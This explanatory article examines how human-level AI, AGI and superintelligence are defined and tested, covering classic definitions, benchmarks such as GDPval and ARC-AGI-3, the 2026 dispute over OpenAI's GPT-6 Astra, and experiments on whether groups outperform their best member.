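# Human-level AI and superintelligence: how the two thresholds are defined and tested

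## What do "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" mean?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, such as reading, calculating, planning and holding a conversation. Superintelligence, often called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is far more capable than that. The most demanding definition requires it to outperform even the best groups of people on virtually every task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means much the same as human-level AI, but writers disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify, and some require it to surpass anything a person can do.

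Philosophers and computer scientists have used the ideas of human-level AI and superintelligence since the 1960s. The terms now also appear in company mission statements and draft laws, but people still disagree about what they mean. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which a familiar term gives people the impression that they share a goal when they do not. Both thresholds compare machines with people, and much of the disagreement is about which people and which abilities to compare.

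### The classic definitions

The oldest of the standard definitions comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must be far better than the cleverest individual at every intellectual activity. Good's reason was that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this process an "intelligence explosion". The argument requires superiority only in designing machines, so Good's definition is much stricter than the argument needs.

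Small changes in wording can move the threshold a long way. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) bases its definition of an "intelligent machine" on Good's, but requires only that the machine be "on a par with" many, if not all, of the intellectual activities of any human. This changes the threshold from superiority (performance above that of a stated group of people) to parity (performance equal to theirs). Fox's threshold is still higher than it looks, because nobody is both the best mathematician and the best negotiator in the world. A machine that matched the best person in each activity would therefore outperform every individual overall.

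In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) applied the word "superintelligence" to an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The comparison is again with outstanding individuals, though "practically every" allows a few exceptions that Good's "all" does not. Bostrom also ruled out organisations. A company or the scientific community can do things that no individual can, he wrote, but neither is an intellect, and in many fields both do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His definition does not settle whether a superintelligence would outperform the scientific community at science. Other writers do require this, including Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012),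 who write of systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole".

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* tentatively defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans at cognitive tasks in "virtually all domains of interest", and it also allows for a "collective" form. This definition no longer mentions the best human brains and compares the intellect only with "humans". Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom, quotes another of his definitions, which makes the comparison with "the best current human minds", but across "many very general cognitive domains" rather than virtually all. Bostrom concedes that this wording is vague, and it would be unfair to read much into single words, but anyone who wants to test for superintelligence has to choose one version.

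In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is far beyond human level, perhaps at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses these levels to argue that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this.

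As Chalmers acknowledges, this ladder assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that one can measure in any system and compare. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Blili-Hamelin and colleagues include in their collection of definitions, held in 1976 that intelligence means nothing until someone specifies a domain of thought and action. Shanahan (2012) borrows the term AI+ but relies less on "a notional scale of intelligence". The objection applies most strongly to the mouse yardstick, since it is hard to think of a test that would give informative scores for a mouse, a physicist and a machine. In practice, researchers compare performance on particular tasks, which avoids the problem.

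OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The systems must therefore do better than people, although only at most valuable work and by no stated margin. The name makes this threshold easy to mistake for human level. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a similar threshold in 2005, that machines could automate most of the tasks people do for pay, but machines could meet that threshold without outperforming people. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar set a higher one in 2023, writing that AGI arrives when an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Their AGI is nearly Good's ultraintelligent machine, so the meaning of the term depends on who is using it.

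Even OpenAI's own documents leave the meaning of these terms unclear. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone and warns against a few companies controlling "superintelligence", but he defines neither AGI nor superintelligence.

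### Narrow and general superiority

Machines have long outperformed people at some tasks. Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and according to Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, the chess programs that now come with any laptop are far stronger than Deep Blue. These programs are superhuman at chess, where they meet the hardest part of Good's definition by far surpassing any human, however clever. But they are not superintelligent, because they cannot read a letter or plan a journey. Wilks explains that Bostrom's definition includes the phrase "many domains" because a pocket calculator would otherwise qualify.

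A chess program is superior only at chess, whereas superintelligence requires general superiority. A 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, summarised by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, distinguishes performance, meaning how well a system does a task, from generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. Either can be high while the other is low. A ten-year-old, for example, can attempt almost any everyday mental task but is not the best in the world at any of them.

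### Performance and consciousness

None of the classic definitions requires a machine to be conscious. Bostrom leaves open both whether a superintelligence is conscious and what it is made of, which could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Mark Gubrud, who wrote of "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, said such systems need not be conscious as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a factory or planning a battle.

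In a rival tradition, the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has a mind, which he then argued against. On a view like Searle's, a machine might reproduce everything an intelligent person does and still lack understanding. Chalmers thinks this objection fails, but his definitions don't depend on that. He stipulates that intelligence is judged wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces, because a system with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. The stipulation also keeps the thresholds testable, since researchers can compare outputs but have no accepted test for experience.

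### Five choices behind every threshold

A definition based on performance can't be tested until someone chooses the set of tasks (*T*), the group of people to compare with (*G*), the time and tools each side gets (*K*), the margin (*m*) and reliability (*r*) that count as a win, and the share of tasks the system must cover (*c*). A full claim of superiority is then that, on at least a share *c* of the tasks in *T*, the system beats *G* by at least *m* in at least a fraction *r* of trials, with both sides working under conditions *K*. A claim of parity replaces "beats *G* by at least *m*" with "stays within *m* of *G*".

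Suppose a tenant in Berlin gets a letter in German from her landlord about a heating repair and needs it in English. Researchers give 100 such letters to an AI system and to professional translators, who have a dictionary and an hour for each letter. A bilingual judge finds a serious mistake in 4 of the system's translations and in 4 of the professionals'. (All figures in this example are invented.) On this test, the system has reached parity with professional translators.

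Changing only the tasks can change how the same system compares with people. If the 100 letters come in twenty languages, hardly any translator can read them all, and the system is far ahead of every individual in the test. If the tenant also needs someone to call the landlord and agree on a date, a system that handles only text falls behind. Researchers usually choose the tasks by using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare different systems. A good score doesn't guarantee good work outside the test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that benchmarks reflect real use poorly, partly because test material leaks into training data and developers tune their systems to the test.

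The choice of people can matter just as much. The tenant's neighbour, who remembers some German from school, gets 30 of the original letters wrong, so the system is clearly better than him. If a second translator checks the first one's work, the pair might get only 1 letter wrong, and the same system output is then worse than theirs. "Human-level" could refer to the neighbour, the professional or the pair. A human baseline, which is the measured score of people on the same test, is therefore of little use to readers unless they know who those people were.

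Time and tools are easier to overlook. If the translators have two minutes per letter instead of an hour, they will make many more mistakes, while a system that needs only seconds will do as well as before, so parity again becomes superiority. The machine's performance also depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The harness matters especially for an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, for instance by looking up the tenancy law, drafting a reply and sending it.

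Chalmers and Bostrom disagree about whether outperforming humans in speed should count toward superintelligence. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a machine that only became faster would not have become more intelligent. But Bostrom denies that the scientific community is a superintelligence partly because it cannot keep up a conversation in real time.

Whether a system counts as better than a human translator depends on the margin and reliability of its lead. Suppose the judge compares the translations in pairs, without knowing which is which, and prefers the system's version in 55 of 100 cases. If any lead counts, the system is superior. But two equally good translators would produce a split at least that favourable to the system about 18 times in 100 by luck alone, so a careful researcher would report parity. With 550 wins in 1,000 comparisons, luck would produce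 such a result less than once in a thousand times, so the lead is almost certainly real, but it is still too small to fit Good's phrase "far surpass". An average can also hide rare but serious errors. A system that writes better English in 95 of 100 letters but drops a "not" in the other 5 would win on most measures of quality, yet a tenant who relies on it may miss an important appointment.

Coverage is the share of tasks on which the system meets the standard. Suppose the tenant's correspondence involves ten tasks, from translating letters to checking bills, and the system does better than a professional assistant on seven, equally well on one and worse on two. The system outperforms the assistant under the charter's "most" but not under Bostrom's "practically every". It would also fail a rule that demanded at least parity on all ten. The charter's "most economically valuable work" could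 refer to most occupations, most working hours or most of the wages paid, and these would give different answers for a system that was strong in a few highly paid professions.

The classic definitions settle some of these choices and leave others open:

| Definition | Tasks | People | Time and tools | Margin and reliability | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1965 | Intellectual activities | Any individual, however clever | Open | Far ahead; reliability open | All |
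| Bostrom's superintelligence, 1998 | Fields, including wisdom and social skills | The best human brains | Open | Much smarter; reliability open | Practically every field |
| Bostrom's superintelligence, 2014 | Cognitive domains of interest | "Humans" | Open | Greatly ahead; reliability open | Virtually all |
| Chalmers's AI, 2010 | A single measure of intelligence | An average human | Speed alone does not count | At least equal; reliability open | Open |
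| Chalmers's AI++, 2010 | A single measure of intelligence | The most intelligent human | Speed alone does not count | The gap between human and mouse; reliability open | Open |
| OpenAI's AGI, 2018 | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | "Highly autonomous", otherwise open | Any lead; reliability open | Most |

Good and his successors were describing machines that did not exist, so they had little reason to specify a time limit or a list of permitted tools, but anyone who runs a test must specify both. Reliability is the larger gap, because none of the six definitions specifies how often a machine can fail at a task and still count as better at it than a person.

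## How is human-level AI measured, and has it been reached?

By late 2026, AI systems had matched or beaten individual people on several tests designed to compare the two. People who accept these results still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived, partly because there is more than one way to set the threshold. Researchers can rank a system within a human population, check it against a profile of human abilities, or compare its work with that of paid professionals.

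### Percentiles of a population

Morris and colleagues (2023) proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI", whose rows are levels of performance and whose columns divide systems into narrow and general ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the thresholds for the upper rows. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The lower rows are "Emerging" systems and, at level 0, tools that involve no AI.

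According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is rated at the Virtuoso level among narrow systems, while the general systems of around 2024 had reached only the Emerging level. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains, so a system could be rated Competent even if a person had to approve each of its steps.

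"Competent" is the level closest to the usual idea of human-level AI, but it is harder to reach than it sounds. If "skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, the comparison group changes with every task. The system would have to match the median translator at translating and the median accountant at preparing a company's tax return, which hardly anyone could do.

The grid's top level, "Superhuman", compares the system with individuals, so it is less demanding than the strictest definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to beat the best groups.

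Percentiles also rank a system against people without measuring how much better or worse it performs. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 90th can take only a tiny improvement if the professionals in the comparison are almost equally good, but it takes a large one if their skill varies widely.

The grid has drawn criticism for treating a system as either general or not. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an alternative from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks, which leaves revisions to the laboratory that wrote the framework.

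A more practical problem is that researchers need to know how skilled adults perform on most tasks to place a system on the grid, and they mostly lack that data. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, finds that existing tests miss part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a new list of abilities to test. Until someone collects the human scores, any claim that a 2026 model is Competent or Expert overall is an estimate.

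### A profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with a single well-educated adult. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as that adult's, and explicitly excludes the combined knowledge of all educated adults from the comparison.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from over a century of ability tests and that has shaped nearly all the major IQ tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. They select ten broad domains and give each 10% of an "AGI Score", where 100% means AGI. They divide each domain's 10% among narrower abilities. In visual processing, for example, perceiving images and videos is worth 4%, generating them 3%, reasoning about them 2% and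 scanning a complex picture 1%.

They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
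| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scores full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage, which covers abilities such as recalling a story later or sticking to a user's correction over time. Researchers call this mix of great strength on some tasks and failure on others a jagged profile.

Hendrycks and colleagues have not published newer scores. In August 2026, their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although developers had released much stronger models by then. The 57% score is therefore a year out of date and does not show how far the best current systems are from AGI.

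The score depends on human judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, with examples, and leave examiners to decide whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. Examiners can rephrase a question or ask a similar one, which protects against developers who train their models on the test questions. But two examiners can also arrive at different scores. A score of 100% requires mastery in every tested area, so many people with degrees would presumably fall short of it.

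Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because adding up the domains can hide a failure in one of them. An invented example with three domains shows how. A housing charity wants an AI assistant to follow a tenant's dispute with her landlord for several months. It tests two systems on reading, calculating and remembering, with 100 as the level of a well-educated adult:

| System | Reading | Calculating | Remembering | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
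|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 | 5 | 65 | 36 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Both systems average 65. System A understands the lease and works out the unpaid rent almost as well as the adult would, but a week later it has forgotten what the landlord agreed to on the phone. It would be the better choice for a single letter but a very poor one for a case that lasts months. The ordinary average does not distinguish the systems because 30 extra points in each of two domains make up for 60 missing points in the third.

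The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, penalises the weak domain. It belongs to a family of averages that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies to the ten domains. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, each average has the form ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*). With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest domains count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest single score as *p* becomes very negative. The choice of *p* greatly affects GPT-5's result, because GPT-5 scores zero in one domain and its geometric mean is therefore zero.

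The right average depends on whether a system's strengths can compensate for its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical. They describe how developers make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by feeding it very long records of earlier work. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they are expensive and create a brittle illusion of generality. Developers have kept using them. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the flagship model it released in September 2026, the model can keep notes during long coding jobs and search its earlier messages for details that the notes missed. If the charity's assistant could reliably find the landlord's promise in its notes, the tenant would have little reason to care whether psychologists would call that memory.

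### Comparison with paid professionals

*GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, compares finished work and avoids questions about the structure of the mind. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within those sectors, they chose the 44 occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of digital tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or a set of slides, and takes an expert seven hours on average.

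For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's work with the human expert's without being told which was which. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The graders had to weigh style and layout as well as correctness, and pairs of graders agreed only 71% of the time. They may also have recognised some of the models, because OpenAI's often used dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

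The main result is the share of comparisons in which graders found the model's work better than the expert's or equally good. Because ties count in the model's favour, parity requires a score above 50%. For example, if a judge compares two equally good translators 100 times, prefers each one's version 40 times and calls the other 20 ties, each translator scores 60%. A model would then need 60% to equal a professional, and more if ties were more common. A score below 50% always means that the model lost more often than it won.

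In the original study the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, which put it behind the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which is hard to reconcile with that figure. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of its comparisons, so it would merely equal the professionals only if about 70% of the comparisons were ties, which seems unlikely when graders so often disagree. The model was therefore probably ahead of the individual experts on these tasks, although the figure comes from OpenAI, which built both the model and the test.

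GDPval leaves out much of what real jobs involve. Each request comes with all the necessary context, whereas a new employee may need days to find out what a client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models performed worse when given less of this context. GDPval also excludes physical work, tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge and tasks that involve communicating with other people. A high score therefore shows that a model can produce the requested document, but is little evidence that it could hold the job.

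OpenAI's results for Astra do not include GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran Astra on GDPval tasks and reported that the model needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5. But its version of the benchmark gives each model an Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head contests as in chess, rather than a win rate against professionals.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

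Unlike GDPval, which gives models full instructions, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 gives them none. It consists of small turn-based games, each with several levels, and the player must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark therefore scores players on how few actions they need, as a rough measure of how quickly they learn.

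The score for each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to the system's actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and a system 100, so the system scores (10/100)², or 1%. With 20 actions it would score 25%. The human figure comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation did not select for skill at puzzles. It is the median among those who completed the level, so people who gave up do not lower the standard.

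In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the ARC-AGI-3 games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. But GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, so a system could perform at or above expert level on a well-specified task and far below an ordinary member of the public in an unfamiliar game.

In September, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

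Astra could have scored 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human median, or by playing some levels about as efficiently as people do and failing others. The second explanation fits better with ARC Prize's observation that frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules.

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large gain.

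The Standard harness is clearly fairer for comparing models with each other, but there is a good case for using the adapter to compare Astra with people, because human players remember why they made their last move without having to write it down. In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had passed human parity on this measure, which compares it with typical members of the public who finished the level.

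### The dispute of 2026

Well before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in an early 2026 comment in *Nature* that AI already had general intelligence. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarises their method as looking for increasingly demanding evidence, as people do when they judge one another, rather than relying on one decisive test. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models meet the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the third.

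Chen and colleagues are right that nobody makes a colleague sit ten psychological tests before calling her intelligent. But we can skip the tests because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly remember last week's conversation, so the medal is evidence of many other abilities. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage suggest that the same inference is unsafe for machines. Chen and colleagues could reply that such memory is not essential to intelligence, but then the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to their comment, objects that they move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the two were the same, and doubts that they are asking the right question.

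The dispute reached a wider public on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He presented this as his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test.

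OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The launch results do not show that Astra meets this definition. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, the best result in the table, but the table has no human score for comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, Astra scored 57.2%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. Any case for calling Astra AGI rests mainly on results such as the one on ARC-AGI-3.

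ARC Prize called Astra's results on its benchmark a major milestone but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear endings, and ARC Prize does not regard them as representative of the real world.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also disputed that Astra is AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and OpenAI's launch results do not include a score on that paper's test.

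By November, some people were making the same kind of claim about superintelligence. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 19th-century problem, together with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived, though he named no model and gave no specific evidence in his post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that this would be a strange kind of superintelligence, since no car can yet drive itself in all conditions and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the proof holds, it is one achievement in one field by a person and a machine together, whereas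 the classic definitions of superintelligence require superiority in nearly every field.

### Disagreements about facts and definitions

Much of this dispute is about how to define AGI, which no experiment could settle. LeCun counts driving and robotics, whereas the Levels of AGI grid and *A Definition of AGI* both leave out physical skills. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve its games in the Standard harness, while someone who cares only about results could accept any software the developer supplies. Chen and colleagues would call a system generally intelligent even if gaps in its abilities kept it well below 100% on the ten-domain score.

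Other disagreements are about facts. It is an open question whether Astra's skill at small games with fixed rules carries over to situations where the rules change. Nobody has published a test of whether professionals would still prefer a model's work if the model had to find out for itself what the client wanted. Researchers could also test whether a system with good notes remembers as much after three months as an educated adult. The answers could change minds on either side, provided people had said in advance what results they would accept.

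On current evidence, the best systems very probably match individual professionals on self-contained digital tasks, and Astra has outperformed the typical successful player on ARC-AGI-3 when it can use its own memory features. No published score supports the broader claim that a system matches a well-educated adult in all ten domains. That claim may be true of some 2026 model or may soon become true, but the most recent published profile included a score of zero.

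Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" that guides the field, because this makes it harder to decide which goals are worthwhile and who should choose them. They want researchers to pursue several specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) write that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic interests of those trying to build it, and that the term helps technology companies avoid accountability.

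The events of 2026 support part of this criticism. Brockman could announce an "AGI era" without committing to any test, which he couldn't have done with a specific goal such as an assistant that keeps a tenant's case in order for three months. But the alternatives can be vague too. If the field needs a unifying goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", but agreeing on when someone had achieved that would be at least as hard as agreeing on when someone had achieved AGI. The pursuit of AGI has also produced useful measurements. ARC Prize built its games to find the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and they exposed a weakness in GPT-5.5 that its results on professional work gave little reason to expect.

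## How much more can a group of people do than its best member?

Groups of people usually do better than their average member, but they beat their best member only on certain kinds of task. This matters because the strictest definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform the best groups as well as the best individuals. That requirement raises the threshold a lot for work such as designing an aircraft, where a group can do far more than any of its members, but very little for chess, where a team can hardly do better than let its strongest player choose the moves.

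### Pooling and voting

Suppose the heating fails in a block of flats and five neighbours look for the fault. Each has an independent 20% chance of working out what is wrong. They can test any idea by seeing whether the radiators get warm, so the group succeeds if at least one member has the right idea. The probability that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The group therefore succeeds about 67% of the time, more than three times as often as any one neighbour.

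If each of *n* people has probability *p* of solving a problem alone, the group solves it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This formula comes from Lorge and Solomon's *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (1955). The formula holds if members succeed or fail independently and the group always recognises a right answer once someone finds it.

Now suppose the neighbours cannot test their ideas. They have to order a spare part, and they will order one only if a majority agrees on it. At least three of the five must then name the right part, which happens only about 6% of the time, so the group would do better to pick one neighbour at random and let him decide. (If the most popular part won even without a majority, the group could do better than 6%, because two correct votes might be enough when the wrong guesses are scattered.)

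| Chance that each person is right | Five people who recognise the right answer | Five people who need a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 94% |

Majority voting makes a group more accurate than its members if each of them is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is usually wrong.

When hardly anyone can solve a problem, a larger group is much more likely to succeed, provided its members can recognise the solution. If one person in a thousand can solve it, five people chosen at random have a 0.5% chance of success, while a thousand people have a 63% chance. But according to the formula, a group never solves a problem that none of its members would have solved alone. It gets a higher total score than any of its members only because different members solve different problems.

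Lorge and Solomon used the formula to re-examine an experiment that the psychologist Marjorie Shaw had run about twenty years earlier. Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries.

| Puzzle | Students alone | Groups of four | Formula's prediction for groups |
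|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands crossing a river | 14% | 60% | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Moving a stack of discs | 10% | 40% | 33% |

People had cited Shaw's results as evidence that discussion makes groups better at solving problems. For two of the puzzles, the formula accounts for most of the groups' advantage without assuming that discussion helps. Chance could easily explain the rest, since there were only five groups. But three groups solved the missionaries puzzle, which no student had solved alone.

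Lorge and Solomon's explanation is that people solve such puzzles in stages. If one member works out the first stage and another the second, the group can solve a puzzle that neither could have finished alone. Shaw's record of mistakes in the husbands puzzle supports this, since 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong but none of the groups did. A two-stage version of the model predicts that 61% of groups would solve that puzzle, almost exactly the observed figure. The close match is weak evidence because Lorge and Solomon chose some of the model's inputs to fit the data. Still, combining stages is a plausible way for a group to do more than any of its members could alone.

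### What experiments on groups have found

The psychologist Ivan Steiner argued in 1972 that groups fall short of what their members' abilities would allow. *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* summarises his view as a formula in which a group's actual productivity is at most its potential productivity minus "process loss". If the five neighbours find the fault only half the time because nobody listens to the quiet tenant who has worked it out, their process loss is 17 percentage points. A textbook from BCcampus, a Canadian publisher of open course materials, gives a later version of the formula that adds "process gain", so a group can exceed its potential.

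Some of the clearest evidence of process gain comes from a code-breaking task. The experimenter secretly assigns the digits 0 to 9 to the letters A to J. On each trial, the players propose a sum such as A + B and receive the answer in letters. They then guess part of the code and learn whether they were right. A well-chosen sum can reveal a lot. If A + B = DG, for example, then D must be 1, because two different digits add up to 17 at most.

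*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues, 2006) compared groups with the same number of people working alone. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the individuals and proposed more complex sums. Pairs did not have this advantage, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three outperformed the best individuals on a similar task.

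The task suits groups unusually well, because members can settle most disagreements with arithmetic and get a definite reply to every guess. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four had to work out a hidden rule from examples. They were as good as the best of four individuals at rejecting impossible rules, but only as good as the second-best at finding the correct one. So in some of these groups, someone probably had the right rule but failed to convince the others.

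Experiments like these give conflicting results partly because each uses only one or a few tasks. In *The Task Space*, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 1,231 people do 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, either alone or in groups of three or six. They compared each real group with a "nominal group", a set of the same number of people who had worked separately.

The real groups outperformed a randomly chosen member of the nominal group in 93% of the experimental conditions, but its best member in only 26%. Depending on the task, groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

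The strongest predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could verify the right answer. Groups beat the best individual at building words from letters, because anyone can see whether a word is valid, but not at writing advertisements, where they had to argue about which ad was more appealing. Moral dilemmas were among their worst tasks. Hu told Knowledge at Wharton that bringing different perspectives to an ambiguous problem is very inefficient and can lead to conflict, though people often expect those perspectives to make groups best at such problems.

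A group can outperform the best individual and still produce less than several people of that ability could. When Hu and colleagues asked for ways of sorting food into categories, groups produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three people working at that individual's level could have produced up to three times as many as the individual, if no two had the same idea.

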